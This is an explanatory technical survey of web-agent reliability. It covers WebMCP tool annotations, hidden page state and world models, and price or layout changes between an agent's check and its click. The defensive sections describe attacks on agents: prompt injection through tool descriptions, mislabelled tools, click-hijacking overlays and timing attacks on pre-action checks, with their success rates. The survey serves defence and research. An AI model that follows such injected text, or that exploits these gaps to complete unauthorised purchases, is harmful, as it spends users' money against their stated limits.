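The agent reads the function's name, description and inputs, then calls it with its chosen values. Chrome's overview of WebMCP, from Chrome for Developers (2026), argues that this is more reliable than clicking, which can take many steps that the agent must interpret. With a declared function, the site states what the function is for, and a layout shift cannot redirect the call. The overview gives no measurements. The closest evidence is from *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), in which most models completed more desktop tasks, in fewer steps, when they had declared tools as well as mouse and keyboard. However, the benchmark's developers supplied those tools, whereas tools on the web may come from sites with a commercial interest.

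A declared tool protects the user from a fare increase only if the site designs it to. The `book_flight` example takes a flight and a number of passengers but no price, so if the fare rises to $620 before the call arrives, the agent cannot make the call fail. An airline could add an input for the highest acceptable total, which would let the server enforce the user's $600 limit when it takes the order.

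WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome (from version 149) and Edge (from version 159) are testing it on live sites that sign up. The ChatGPT desktop app supports it as "site tools", which users can switch off, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is not on the standards track of the W3C, the web's main standards body.

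The new trust is mostly in the annotations. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `consequentialHint` marks one with significant or irreversible effects, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises site developers to use the second hint for booking travel and transferring money. In its security guidance (Chrome for Developers, 2026), it advises agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise.

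That exception depends on the site labelling its tools correctly. A shop could dishonestly mark its purchase tool as read-only, or forget to set `consequentialHint`, which is off by default. MCP has similar hints, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that its specification treats them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. Agent builders would be safer applying the same rule to WebMCP and using a site's hints only to add confirmations.

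Even honest hints can be too coarse. Two yes-or-no hints cannot distinguish a ticket with free cancellation from one without. Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes implied by MCP's hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found 118 differences. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent act where their labels required approval. The labels are themselves uncertain, so these figures are not error rates. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with the help of AI suggestions, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched.

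The model also reads tool descriptions and results as text, so they can carry an indirect prompt injection. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI puts every site-tool call through a safety review and applies its standard rules for purchases, messages and deletions. In W3C TAG's *Incubation*, the notes of a review by the W3C's architecture group, some reviewers doubt that sites need a separate channel for agents, and one position is that the accessibility tree could carry the same information. Another participant expected people to exploit WebMCP. Using the accessibility tree has a drawback too, because some sites already fill accessibility labels with text meant for agents instead of people, according to the notes.

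Sites can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by adding a name and a description. When an agent calls the tool, the browser fills in the form and, by default, waits for the user to press "Submit" (Klepper and Beaufort, *Declarative API*, 2026). If the site adds the attribute `toolautosubmit`, the browser submits the form without waiting. The default is a weak safeguard for a purchase, because an agent that can click could press "Submit" itself. WebMCP does not stop an agent from using a page's other controls (Microsoft, *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP*, 2026).

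## What the agent cannot see: hidden state, memory and prediction

Suppose an agent buying a plane ticket clicks "Buy now" and the checkout form is replaced by the message "Something went wrong. Please try again." The airline may or may not have recorded the order, and the page looks the same either way. If the airline did record it, trying again buys a second ticket.

### Partial observability in symbols

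Researchers describe such situations with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, write it as (S, A, O, T, Z):

| Symbol | Meaning | In the ticket task |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states | The airline's fares, seats and orders, the browser's cookies, the whole page and its scroll position |
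| A | Actions | Click, type, scroll, open an address, stop |
| O | Observations | The accessibility tree or screenshot that the model receives |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | Transition function: the probability that action a turns state s into s′ | The chance that a click on "Buy now" leads to a recorded order, a declined card or an expired fare |
| Z(o \| s) | Observation function: the probability that state s produces observation o | Which page the agent sees once the airline has, or has not, recorded the order |

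"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation o but never the state s. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats both functions as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. This is a simplification for an airline's site, where another customer may take the last cheap seat.

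In the failed purchase, the states "no order" and "order recorded" both produce the error page. An agent that reasoned with probabilities would keep a belief b(s), its estimate of how likely each state is, and update it after every action with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that one such error page in ten hides a recorded order. Capturing the page again leaves the probability at 10%, because the page is equally likely to appear whether or not an order was recorded. If the agent instead opens the user's list of bookings and finds the order, it knows the order was recorded. How much an empty list lowers the probability depends on how quickly the airline updates the list. If a new order has only an even chance of appearing within a minute, an empty list after a minute lowers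 the probability from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. The agent should then wait and check the list again before it retries the purchase.

Ordinary web agents don't do this calculation. They keep a growing text log of actions and observations, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that this log lacks a "sufficient statistic of history", a summary, such as the belief b, that preserves everything in the past that bears on the next decision. The paper also claims that no amount of reasoning over raw text can recover what Bayes' rule provides. That seems too strong for this example, since a capable model could notice that two explanations fit the error page and then open the bookings list, although nothing in the usual loop makes it do so.

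### Four places where a fact can be hidden

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, divide the state into a persistent part, such as server data and cookies, and a temporary part, such as page elements and scroll position. This helps an agent decide what it can undo. To find a missing fact, the agent also needs to know where to look:

| Where the fact is | Ticket example | How the agent can find it |
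|---|---|---|
| Off-screen or in a collapsed part of the page | A card fee below the window's edge, or baggage rules under "Fare details" | Scroll, or open the collapsed part |
| On an earlier page | The $640 fare on another site | Consult its notes, or go back to the page |
| In the server's records | Whether the order exists | Load a page that the server builds from those records |
| In the site's script | Whether the form accepted the date | Leave the field, look for an error message and read the summary on the next page |

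Scrolling uses up steps, so Dihan and colleagues' agent scrolls only when it has to. If the accessibility tree is small enough, the model receives all of it and the harness turns scrolling off. Otherwise, the model receives the elements in view and can scroll for more. Neither setting reveals text that the site downloads only after a click. The agent has to probe for that text by trying a control to see what it reveals. Probing "Fare details" carries little risk, but probing a button labelled "Continue" is riskier because it may open a review page or submit the payment.

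An agent can easily misread a form because the value a field displays may differ from the value the site has stored. For example, an airline's date field might register a date only when the user picks a day from its calendar. If the agent types "14 March", the accessibility tree shows "14 March" while the site's script still holds the previous value, 13 March. Reading the field again won't reveal the error. The heading on the results page is better evidence, since the site generates it from the date it used for the search.

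The agent has to take the same care with server records. A new capture of an open page may still show an old fare, so the agent has to reload the page or open another one that the server builds afresh. Even then, no page will show some facts, such as whether the bank will decline the card.

### Written memory

The agent depends on its notes for facts from earlier pages. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds memory to the formal description. At step t, the agent has an observation oₜ and a memory buffer Mₜ containing what it stored up to step t − 1. It uses both to choose its action and writes the relevant parts of oₜ into the buffer, which becomes Mₜ₊₁.

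WebChoreArena has 532 tedious tasks on copies of WebArena's sites. In some, the agent collects a large amount of data from one page, such as every review score in a product category. In others, it has to remember information from one page and use it on another, such as pricing rules that it applies to an order. GPT-4o completed 42.8% of WebArena's tasks but only 6.8% of these. GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached 48.3% in the better of two harnesses, close to the 50.2% that students scored. The students' mistakes were mostly oversights, such as missed instructions and miscounts.

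The BrowserGym harness has the model write out its memory at every step, while AgentOccam relies on summaries unless the model chooses a separate action for taking notes. On tasks that span several sites, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 38.5% with BrowserGym and 3.1% with AgentOccam. GPT-5 completed 35.4% with BrowserGym and 21.5% with AgentOccam, but on the shopping site it did better with AgentOccam, at 56.4% against 43.6%. The harnesses differ in other ways too, so memory may not explain all of these results, though Miyai and colleagues credit the compulsory notes for BrowserGym's lead on tasks with a lot to remember.

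Fang and colleagues use another common design. Their agent keeps the full text of only the most recent pages, but keeps its own reasoning and actions from the whole run. Once the page showing the $640 fare is dropped, the agent still has the fare only if the model mentioned it while reasoning. A noted fare may also be out of date, so the agent can use a noted $580 to choose between two sites but should read the fare again before paying.

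### Predicting the page an action would produce

Scrolling, notes and reloading give an agent information about the present and the past. A world model is a program that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. For web agents, it is usually a language model that reads the current page and a proposed action, then writes either a description of the next page or its full text. *DynaWeb* (2026) describes a version that predicts only the changes and applies them to the current page.

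*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) found that language models picked the correct action 49% of the time when they saw only the current page, and 73% when they also saw the actual page that each candidate action would lead to. This gap motivates world models, which are meant to provide some of the same benefit by predicting those pages. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, which has a language model describe the expected outcome of each candidate action and then picks the most promising action. WebDreamer was designed more to improve decisions than to simulate outcomes faithfully.

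WebDreamer has to choose one of its candidates even when all of them are bad. Shen and colleagues built WAC, short for World-model-augmented Action Correction, to let the agent reconsider. Each step runs as follows:

1. A language model decides whether this step needs expert advice. If so, the world model suggests what to do next.
2. The action model proposes several actions, and a filter removes the clearly unreasonable ones.
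3. The world model describes the page that each remaining action would produce, looking one step ahead.
4. A judge model answers a fixed set of questions about each predicted page. The answers give a score of 0 if the action would fail, 0.5 if it would partly complete the task and 1 if it would complete it. The judge also writes down its reasons.
5. If the best score reaches a threshold, the agent carries out that action. Otherwise, the action model receives the rejected actions with the judge's reasons and proposes new ones.

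On the ticket page, the action model might propose "Add insurance". The world model would describe a page with a higher total, the judge would give the action a low score because the user did not ask for insurance, and the action model would try again. When WAC reaches its retry limit, however, it carries out the highest-scoring action even if that score is below the threshold. To use WAC as a safeguard, a developer would have to make it stop and ask the user at that point.

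With the Qwen3-VL-Plus model, WAC completed 24.5% of 233 VisualWebArena tasks, against 22.7% for both WebDreamer and a plain ReAct agent. On Online-Mind2Web's 300 live tasks, it completed 16.0%, against 14.7% for WebDreamer and 12.7% for ReAct. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is about four tasks on each benchmark. When Shen and colleagues added their two components to WebDreamer one at a time, on 56 classified-ads tasks, each raised the score by one task. Gains this small could be due to chance, given how much Wei and colleagues' results on such tasks varied between reruns, though WAC also led on two smaller tests with other models. Shen and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid risky actions, but they measured only task success, not how many harmful actions it prevented.

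WebEvolver trains its predictor instead of relying on a general model. Fang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B attempt 1,516 tasks, kept the runs that the same model judged successful, and trained the agent on them. They used the same runs to train a second copy of Llama to predict the next page's accessibility tree from the current page and the action. They retrained both as the agent collected new runs.

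In training, the predictor replaces the web. The agent proposes an action, the predictor writes the resulting page, and they repeat this for up to seven steps. This produced practice runs for tasks that the agent had failed on real sites. During real tasks, the agent proposes up to three actions, the predictor and the agent simulate the steps that would follow each one, and GPT-4o scores the simulated results.

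| Agent | WebVoyager, 473 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Trained on its own successful runs, three rounds | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Trained on imagined runs as well (WebEvolver) | 42.5% | 22.6% |
| WebEvolver, looking one step ahead | 46.2% | 28.3% |
| WebEvolver, looking two steps ahead | 51.4% | 24.5% |

On WebVoyager, these gains are larger than WAC's. The look-ahead agent scored 44.6% there when GPT-4o replaced the trained predictor, so the training seems to have helped. On Mind2Web-Live, the agent completed three more tasks when it looked one step ahead. GPT-4o both scored the agent's choices during the runs and graded the finished runs, so its grades may have favoured choices it had scored highly.

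### Trying actions on the real site

An agent can also find out what an action does by carrying it out. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores several paths on a site and then commits to the best. The search keeps a queue of states, ordered by score. It goes to the first state in the queue, and GPT-4o judges from the screenshots whether the task is complete, on track or failing. The score is the average of 20 such judgments. The agent then proposes up to five actions, the harness carries out each one, and the resulting states join the queue. The search ends when a state scores high enough or after 20 rounds, and the agent returns to the best state it found.

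Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a sample of 200 tasks, the search agent succeeded on 37.0% when GPT-4o scored the pages and on 43.5% when the benchmark's own verdicts replaced those scores, so some of the remaining failures came from misjudged pages.

Real search would help the ticket buyer because an agent that proceeds to the payment page will see the $25 card fee, which a predictor could only guess. But if "Buy now" is among the five proposed actions, the agent will click it to see the result. Koh and colleagues returned to earlier states by resetting the whole test site and replaying the actions that led there, but an agent cannot reset an airline's site. They say real deployments would have to exclude actions such as placing an order, and suggest either detecting such actions with a classifier or simulating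 them with a world model.

Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator searches real sites more cautiously. It explores reversible actions early and postpones those that might change persistent data. Before an action, it treats links as usually safe and treats buttons and the Enter key as suspect, except for buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". After the action, it inspects the browser's network traffic, because POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change data, while GET requests normally just fetch it. If the action changed something, WebOperator discards all earlier states, since they may no longer exist, and continues the search from the current page.

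With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks, and about 40% of its successful runs went back to an earlier state at least once. Only about 37% of the actions that the first rule flagged changed persistent data. The other flags did little harm because they only postponed an action. It would be more serious to miss a destructive action, such as opening a link that immediately cancels a booking. The network check would come too late to prevent the cancellation, and would not detect it at all if the site used a GET request.

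Even a search that loads real pages does not reveal the full state. Koh and colleagues note that the state may include database entries that the agent cannot read, so GPT-4o scores only what the agent has observed. If a purchase led to an error page, for example, the search would not show whether the order exists.

### How wrong the predictions are

The central objection to world models follows from the POMDP. The true probability of seeing page o′ after action a is:

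P(o′ | s, a) = Σₛ′ Z(o′ | s′) · T(s′ | s, a)

This depends on the state s. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a language model cannot read s and has to work from a prompt describing it, which may omit the evidence that determines what happens next. If the prompt doesn't show whether an order was recorded, the predictor has to give the same forecast either way. Training on more websites cannot remove this limit, though it could teach the model how often each case occurs. WAC would make little use of those frequencies, because its world model writes a single description for each action, and the judge scores that description as if it were the result.

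Fang and colleagues measured how far predicted pages differed from real ones. GPT-4o rated the predictions of their trained model from 0 to 100:

| Steps ahead | Valid page structure | Similarity to the real page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| 4 or more | 50.5 | 39.9 | 45.3 |

Without special training, GPT-4o's predictions scored only 35.7 for similarity at one step. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could identify the next state but became much less reliable over a full procedure.

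These ratings do not separate a wrong layout from a wrong fact, and Fang and colleagues did not count invented facts. In one of their examples, the task was to find the most-starred machine-learning projects created on GitHub since the start of 2023. The predictor correctly produced the sorting menu, including the "Most stars" option, although its training runs had never opened that menu. But it filled the results with the wrong projects, so the imagined run ended with google/ml-metadata as the answer, while the real site led to mlabonne/llm-course. Fang and colleagues consider invented content a minimal risk in their framework. That is reasonable for training, because practicing with the wrong projects still teaches the agent how to sort a list, but in a purchase the predictor could invent the price.

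*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests predictions in a way that is closer to how agents use them. A judge model reads a predicted page and picks which of two real pages it describes. One is the page the action led to, and the other is the page a different action led to from the same starting point. Guessing would score 50%. Predictions from a WebDreamer model scored 74.5%, and those from WebWorld, which writes out whole pages, scored 70.2%. The paper's own model, trained on this matching task, scored 80.8%. Its predictions also helped GPT-4o choose among five candidate actions, raising success on WebArena-Lite from 21.8% to 28.5%. A prediction can therefore be useful without being accurate in every detail, as long as it captures how the outcomes of the candidate actions differ.

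The most direct test of hidden facts used a text game rather than the web. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested three models in a game where an agent finds and moves household objects, and a planning program can work out the best move exactly. They gave each model either its own prediction of each action's outcome or the true outcome. True outcomes raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while the models' own predictions changed it by about 1 point at most. The gap was largest when the best move was to look somewhere new, such as inside an unopened drawer. In those cases, true outcomes raised the share by 18 to 21 points, while predictions changed it by between −3 and +2 points.

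The models also tended to predict success. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked, and the two larger models did this for about a quarter. A purchasing agent with the same tendency would tend to expect a confirmation page after "Buy now", even when the purchase would fail. Some developers of world models now train them to avoid this error. The grading rules in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) penalise a prediction that shows a successful page when the real one was unchanged or blocked, or that gets a form value or an error message wrong.

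Yet over whole games, predictions raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true outcomes did, even though two thirds of the target objects the model expected to find were not there. Chen and Chen explain this as a form of memory. When the model imagined returning to a shelf, it repeated what it had already seen there, and so avoided a wasted trip. A note of the last observation at each place, without any prediction, produced two thirds of the gain. If the same holds on websites, developers may be able to get some of the benefit they attribute to world models from better notes, which require less computation and contain only things the agent has seen.

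Better predictions may not be enough either. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave desktop agents real screenshots of each candidate action's result, obtained by saving and restoring the whole virtual machine. When the agents also had a tutorial for the task, these perfect forecasts made almost no difference. Qwen3.8-27B completed 71.0% of tasks without the forecasts and between 70.1% and 72.3% with them. The judge model often failed to recognise from the screenshots that a task was complete or making progress.

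For the ticket, a prediction is therefore more useful for warning the agent about a click than for approving one. If the world model predicts that a click will add insurance, the agent loses little by checking before it clicks. But a predicted confirmation at $580 adds no information about the fare on the airline's server, so the agent still has to load that fare from the site.

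## When the page changes before the action lands

Suppose the airline's page shows a fare of $500 when the harness captures it. The model reasons for ten seconds, finds that $500 is under the user's $600 limit and outputs a click on "Buy now". Meanwhile, a script on the page has updated the fare to $700. The harness carries out the click, and the user pays $100 more than they allowed, although the model read the page correctly and the click landed on the right button.

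### The check-to-use window

The check-to-use window is the time between the harness capturing the page and the action reaching it. Jiang and colleagues define the failure as a page change during this window that alters the action's binding. In the ticket example, the click is bound to a $500 purchase at the start of the window and a $700 purchase at the end. A rise to $550 would also count, although the user would still want the ticket. A good check is hard to design because the definition covers any change to something the action depends on, whether or not the user would mind.

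Security researchers know this problem from file systems, where they call it time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). A program checks that it may safely write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a protected file, and the program opens that one instead. Operating systems prevent many such attacks by combining the check and the use in a single operation, but browsers offer agents no such operation.

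Most of the window is the time the model takes to reason. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured it on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found an average of 6.51 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Even an honest site's page can change in that time. Advertisements load late, shops rotate their promotions and financial sites refresh their prices every few seconds. A dishonest site can use the same techniques on purpose. For example, a few seconds after the page opens, it can cover a link with a subscription box that a person would notice and close.

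The same problem can arise across several steps. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examines agents that check something with one tool and later act on it with another, for example by looking up a fare and then booking through a separate service. On 66 tasks, combining three countermeasures reduced the share of runs with this weakness only from 12% to 8%.

### DynWeb: fourteen changing pages

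Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a benchmark of nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five cases on real websites. They sort the changes into three kinds:

| Kind of change | Test pages | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves to the next advertisement; a late advertisement pushes a product down | Promotion carousels on eBay and Amazon |
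| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700; a rising share price falls; a product sells out; an auction bid passes the limit | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap; a shared Google Sheet |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires; a CAPTCHA times out | None |

Each case has an instruction and a rule for scoring the result. In the ticket case, the agent should buy only if the price is at most $600. The page that follows the click does not show the new price, so the agent cannot notice the increase there.

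All ten open-source agents tested failed every data case and every expiry case. Seven also failed all five layout cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the layout cases because they act on page elements instead of screen coordinates. Midscene reads the DOM but clicks at coordinates, and it failed the layout cases, so reading the DOM alone does not protect an agent from a layout change.

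These results show that the failures can happen, but they don't measure how common they are. On the test pages, the researchers timed the changes to expose the problem. The scoring on the real websites was also strict. An agent asked for Apple's share price failed if the quote had changed by the time it answered, so any agent that takes several seconds will fail while the market is open. Few users would object to a share price that is several seconds old, but an agent that exceeds the user's limit on a ticket or an auction bid costs them money.

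### Cancelling the action if the page has changed

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, records changes while the model reasons and looks at the record just before the click. In simplified form:

```
1  capture the page and attach two observers
2  while the model is choosing action a:
3      M = recorded changes to the DOM
4      R = recorded changes in element size
5  immediately before carrying out a:
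6      if M and R are both empty, carry out a
7      otherwise, cancel a and alert the user
```

The observers in line 1 are standard browser functions. MutationObserver produces the records in line 3 when a script adds or removes an element, edits text or changes certain attributes, such as a link's address, an accessibility label or whether a button is disabled. The developers leave out cosmetic attributes such as background colour. ResizeObserver produces the records in line 4 when a visible element changes size, which can happen without any change to the DOM.

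The observers run alongside the model, so recording adds almost no delay. At line 5, the harness only has to read what they have collected. When the fare changes from $500 to $700, MutationObserver records the edited text, M is no longer empty, and line 7 cancels the purchase. The check does not have to identify the text as a price or take the user's limit into account.

The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, which had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0% for all three kinds of change. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically needs to reason.

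The agent still failed every case when the system prompt warned it to be careful about page updates. This is unsurprising because the model chooses its action from the captured page and cannot detect later changes.

### The last 0.13 seconds

The harness checks the record and then clicks, so a short gap remains between lines 5 and 6. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds, compared with around 10 seconds without the check. A site could exploit it only by changing the page after the check and before the click.

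They estimate the chance of this with a simple model. Suppose the reasoning time is equally likely to be anything between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. A site that changes the page once, at a time of its choosing, succeeds with a probability of at most:

w / (b − a)

With reasoning times between 10 and 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, the limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, the researchers succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts when they always changed the page after 13 seconds, and in 3 of 1,000 when they picked a random time between 10 and 15 seconds.

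The estimate assumes that a script on the page cannot detect when a click is coming. Many harnesses move the mouse pointer to a button before they press it, and a script can react as soon as the pointer arrives. A hostile page might therefore use the pointer's arrival to time its change, but the researchers did not test this.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a method that reads a database record, checks it and then writes the change as a separate step. When other programs changed the records at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. When the researchers forced a change into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% were unsafe, the same share as with no check. A short gap between check and action protects well against ordinary page updates but may protect poorly against a site that can detect when the gap begins.

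### What the test leaves out

In all 14 cases, the page changes in a way that matters to the task, so the test provides no evidence about how often the check would stop an agent for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts of a page can cause unnecessary alerts, but they did not measure how many.

Page changes could interrupt the agent often. Suppose an advertisement changes every 30 seconds and the model takes 10 seconds to choose each action. The advertisement will change while the model is choosing on about a third of the steps. If the timing is independent across steps, the agent will complete ten steps without an interruption less than 2% of the time. Some airlines show a countdown while they hold a fare. If a script rewrites the countdown every second, the observers will record a change at every step, and the agent will never be able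 to click "Buy now".

The scoring counts wrong actions that went through, not completed tasks, so it does not reflect this drawback. A check that cancelled every action would also reduce failures to 0%. In the expiry cases, cancelling a late submission avoids another rejected password, but the agent still has not logged in.

The check also misses some changes. The observers cover an embedded frame only if it has the same origin as the page, so they would miss a new total inside a payment company's form. They also compare the page only with its earlier state. If the airline raises the fare on its server and the open page still shows $500, the observers record no change and the click goes through.

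### Comparing screenshots

Xu's defence, Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), works for agents that see only a screenshot and may be using any program on the computer. Just before a click, it takes a new screenshot and makes three comparisons with the earlier one:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point, using a standard measure of how similar two images are. If the similarity is below 0.92, where 1 means identical, it cancels the click.
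- It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
- It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.

Xu tested PUSV against an attacker who can already run a program on the user's computer, which is a much stronger position than controlling a website. In one attack, the program hid a window until one second after the screenshot, then raised it over a shop's "Place Order" button. The window showed a prompt to confirm a transfer of $9,999. Without the defence, Claude Opus 4.6 clicked on the window in all 45 trials. PUSV stopped all 45 and also stopped all 135 trials of an attack with pop-ups and full-screen overlays. It added less than 0.1 seconds per action.

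PUSV was almost useless against a change with no visible effect. The attacker covered the web page with a transparent layer that caught the click and sent the order to a different address. The two screenshots were identical, and 97.8% of these attacks succeeded. Xu suggests adding a check of the DOM. Switching on a hidden layer may change only its style, so the check would have to cover style, which is not among the attributes that Jiang and colleagues list as monitored.

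PUSV would probably miss the ticket's price increase as well. On the 1920 by 1080 screen that Xu used, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, while the digit that changes from 5 to 7 covers a few hundred at most in ordinary text. Even inside the square around the click point, one digit would barely affect the similarity. A small banner in the corner, though, changed 1.1% of the pixels and triggered the check. PUSV could cancel a purchase because a new advertisement appeared, yet let one through at the wrong price.

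Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but that is too few trials to establish a low rate. A check that wrongly stopped one action in ten would still have about a 4% chance of raising no false alarms in 30 trials. The trials also took place on a clean desktop where little was moving. On websites that change a lot, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that PUSV lowered an agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3%.

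### Checking only the click target

A check can avoid many false alarms by examining only the element the agent is about to click. Chromium (2025), the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, takes this approach. Its agent code runs a step called "TimeOfUseValidation" immediately before each action and ends the action if the step returns an error.

Chromium looks up the target in the last observation of the page. For a click at coordinates, it checks that the point is still in the same frame, meaning the main page or a page embedded in it, and then compares the element that was at that point with the one there now. If the agent names an element instead, Chromium checks whether something else covers the place where the click would land.

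This would catch a late pop-up over "Buy now" without reacting to an advertisement elsewhere on the page. But the code does not compare text, so a click on the same button would still go through if the price had changed to $700. In a version from January, Chromium blocks an action after a mismatch only if developers have turned on a particular setting. Otherwise, it logs the mismatch and continues. It also continues if it has no earlier record of the target.

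### Checking a stated condition

Another way to avoid false alarms is to specify the conditions an action must meet and check only those. For the ticket, the conditions might be that the click will hit "Buy now" and that the total is at most $600. If the total changed to $550, the check would still pass.

Zheng and colleagues measured the difference on 16 kinds of database operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They changed the data just before each operation, sometimes in a way that made it unsafe and sometimes harmlessly. They then compared three guards:

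| The guard blocks the operation if | Harmless changes that it blocked |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record in question has changed | 80% |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% |

None of the guards let through an unsafe operation that the stated conditions covered. With the condition guard, 74.4% of operations ended safely and successfully, compared with 38.1% for the guard that blocked on any change to the record and 29.0% for the guard that blocked on any change at all. The researchers chose the mixture of harmful and harmless changes, so a real system would have different rates. Web pages are also less orderly than databases. Still, Jiang and colleagues' check works like the broadest of these guards, except that it ignores a few attributes, so these results are the best available evidence of how often it might block safe operations.

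A stated condition guards only against the hazards someone thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read the record. The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The two broader guards caught three.

The trade-off is similar on the ticket page. Judging from their designs, the four kinds of check would probably behave as follows:

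| Change during the window | Any recorded DOM change | Screenshot comparison | Same element at the click point | Right button and total at most $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to $700 | Cancels | Allows | Allows | Cancels |
| The fare rises to $550 | Cancels | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A large advertisement changes | Cancels | Cancels | Allows | Allows |
| A pop-up covers "Buy now" | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
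| The fare becomes non-refundable | Cancels | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Only the check for any DOM change stops the non-refundable purchase, because nobody included refunds in the condition. A harness could combine the methods by checking the target and a stated condition at ordinary steps, and reacting to any change in the text of the order summary before a payment. No study here has tested that combination.

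The harness should also keep its own record of what the page showed, instead of asking the model to repeat it. In one version of Zheng and colleagues' test, the guard relied on the record number in the model's proposal. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its operations were unsafe as a result. When the guard used the number stored by the harness instead, none of the model's operations were unsafe.

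### After a cancelled action

When an action is cancelled, the agent's task is still unfinished, so what the agent is told about the cancellation matters. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe operations and recorded how often four small models tried them again. When told only that the record had changed, and given a possibly outdated copy, the models retried 48.2% of the time. When told that a condition had failed, and given the current data, they retried 5.2% of the time. Naming the condition reduced this to 1.6%. For the ticket, a message such as "Not bought: the total is now $700 and the limit is $600" should work better than "The page has changed".

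Starting the reasoning again is not always the best response, because the page can change again while the model thinks. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, compared three options in small test programs with the Qwen3.8-27B model. The agent could keep its original action, restart with a new screenshot, or update only the detail that had changed, such as the click position. These are the successes in 100 trials:

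| Task | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a balloon drifting at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Click a balloon drifting at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Click a balloon that jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Type a security code that changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

In the first row, the original click would have hit the balloon, but restarting took so long that the new click missed. Restarting added up to 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. The authors had to write separate update rules for each task, so a general web agent could not yet use the method on arbitrary pages.

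Updating is also safe only if the decision still stands. In another of Chen and Wang's tests, a trading signal reverses while the model is reasoning, so the agent has to decide again. In the ticket example, the harness can update the position and click if "Buy now" has only moved down the page, but if the fare has risen, replacing $500 with $700 would complete a purchase the user had ruled out.

### Making the check part of the action

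All of these checks run before the action, so they leave a gap. To remove it, Jiang and colleagues propose two new browser features. The first would freeze a small part of the page for a moment, for example the area around a button, while the agent checks it and clicks. The second would let the agent submit an action together with a condition. For the ticket, the command might look like this:

```
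click(14) only if
    element 14 is still the button "Buy now"
    and the text of the total is still "$500"
```

The browser would test the condition and carry out the click as one operation. If the condition no longer held, the browser would not click but would return an error with the reason, and the agent would look at the page again. The researchers suggest conditions based on an element's identity, its position or a digest of its attributes (a short code that changes when an attribute does). A limit such as "at most $600" would be more useful to the buyer, but the browser would have to find the price in the page's text and interpret it.

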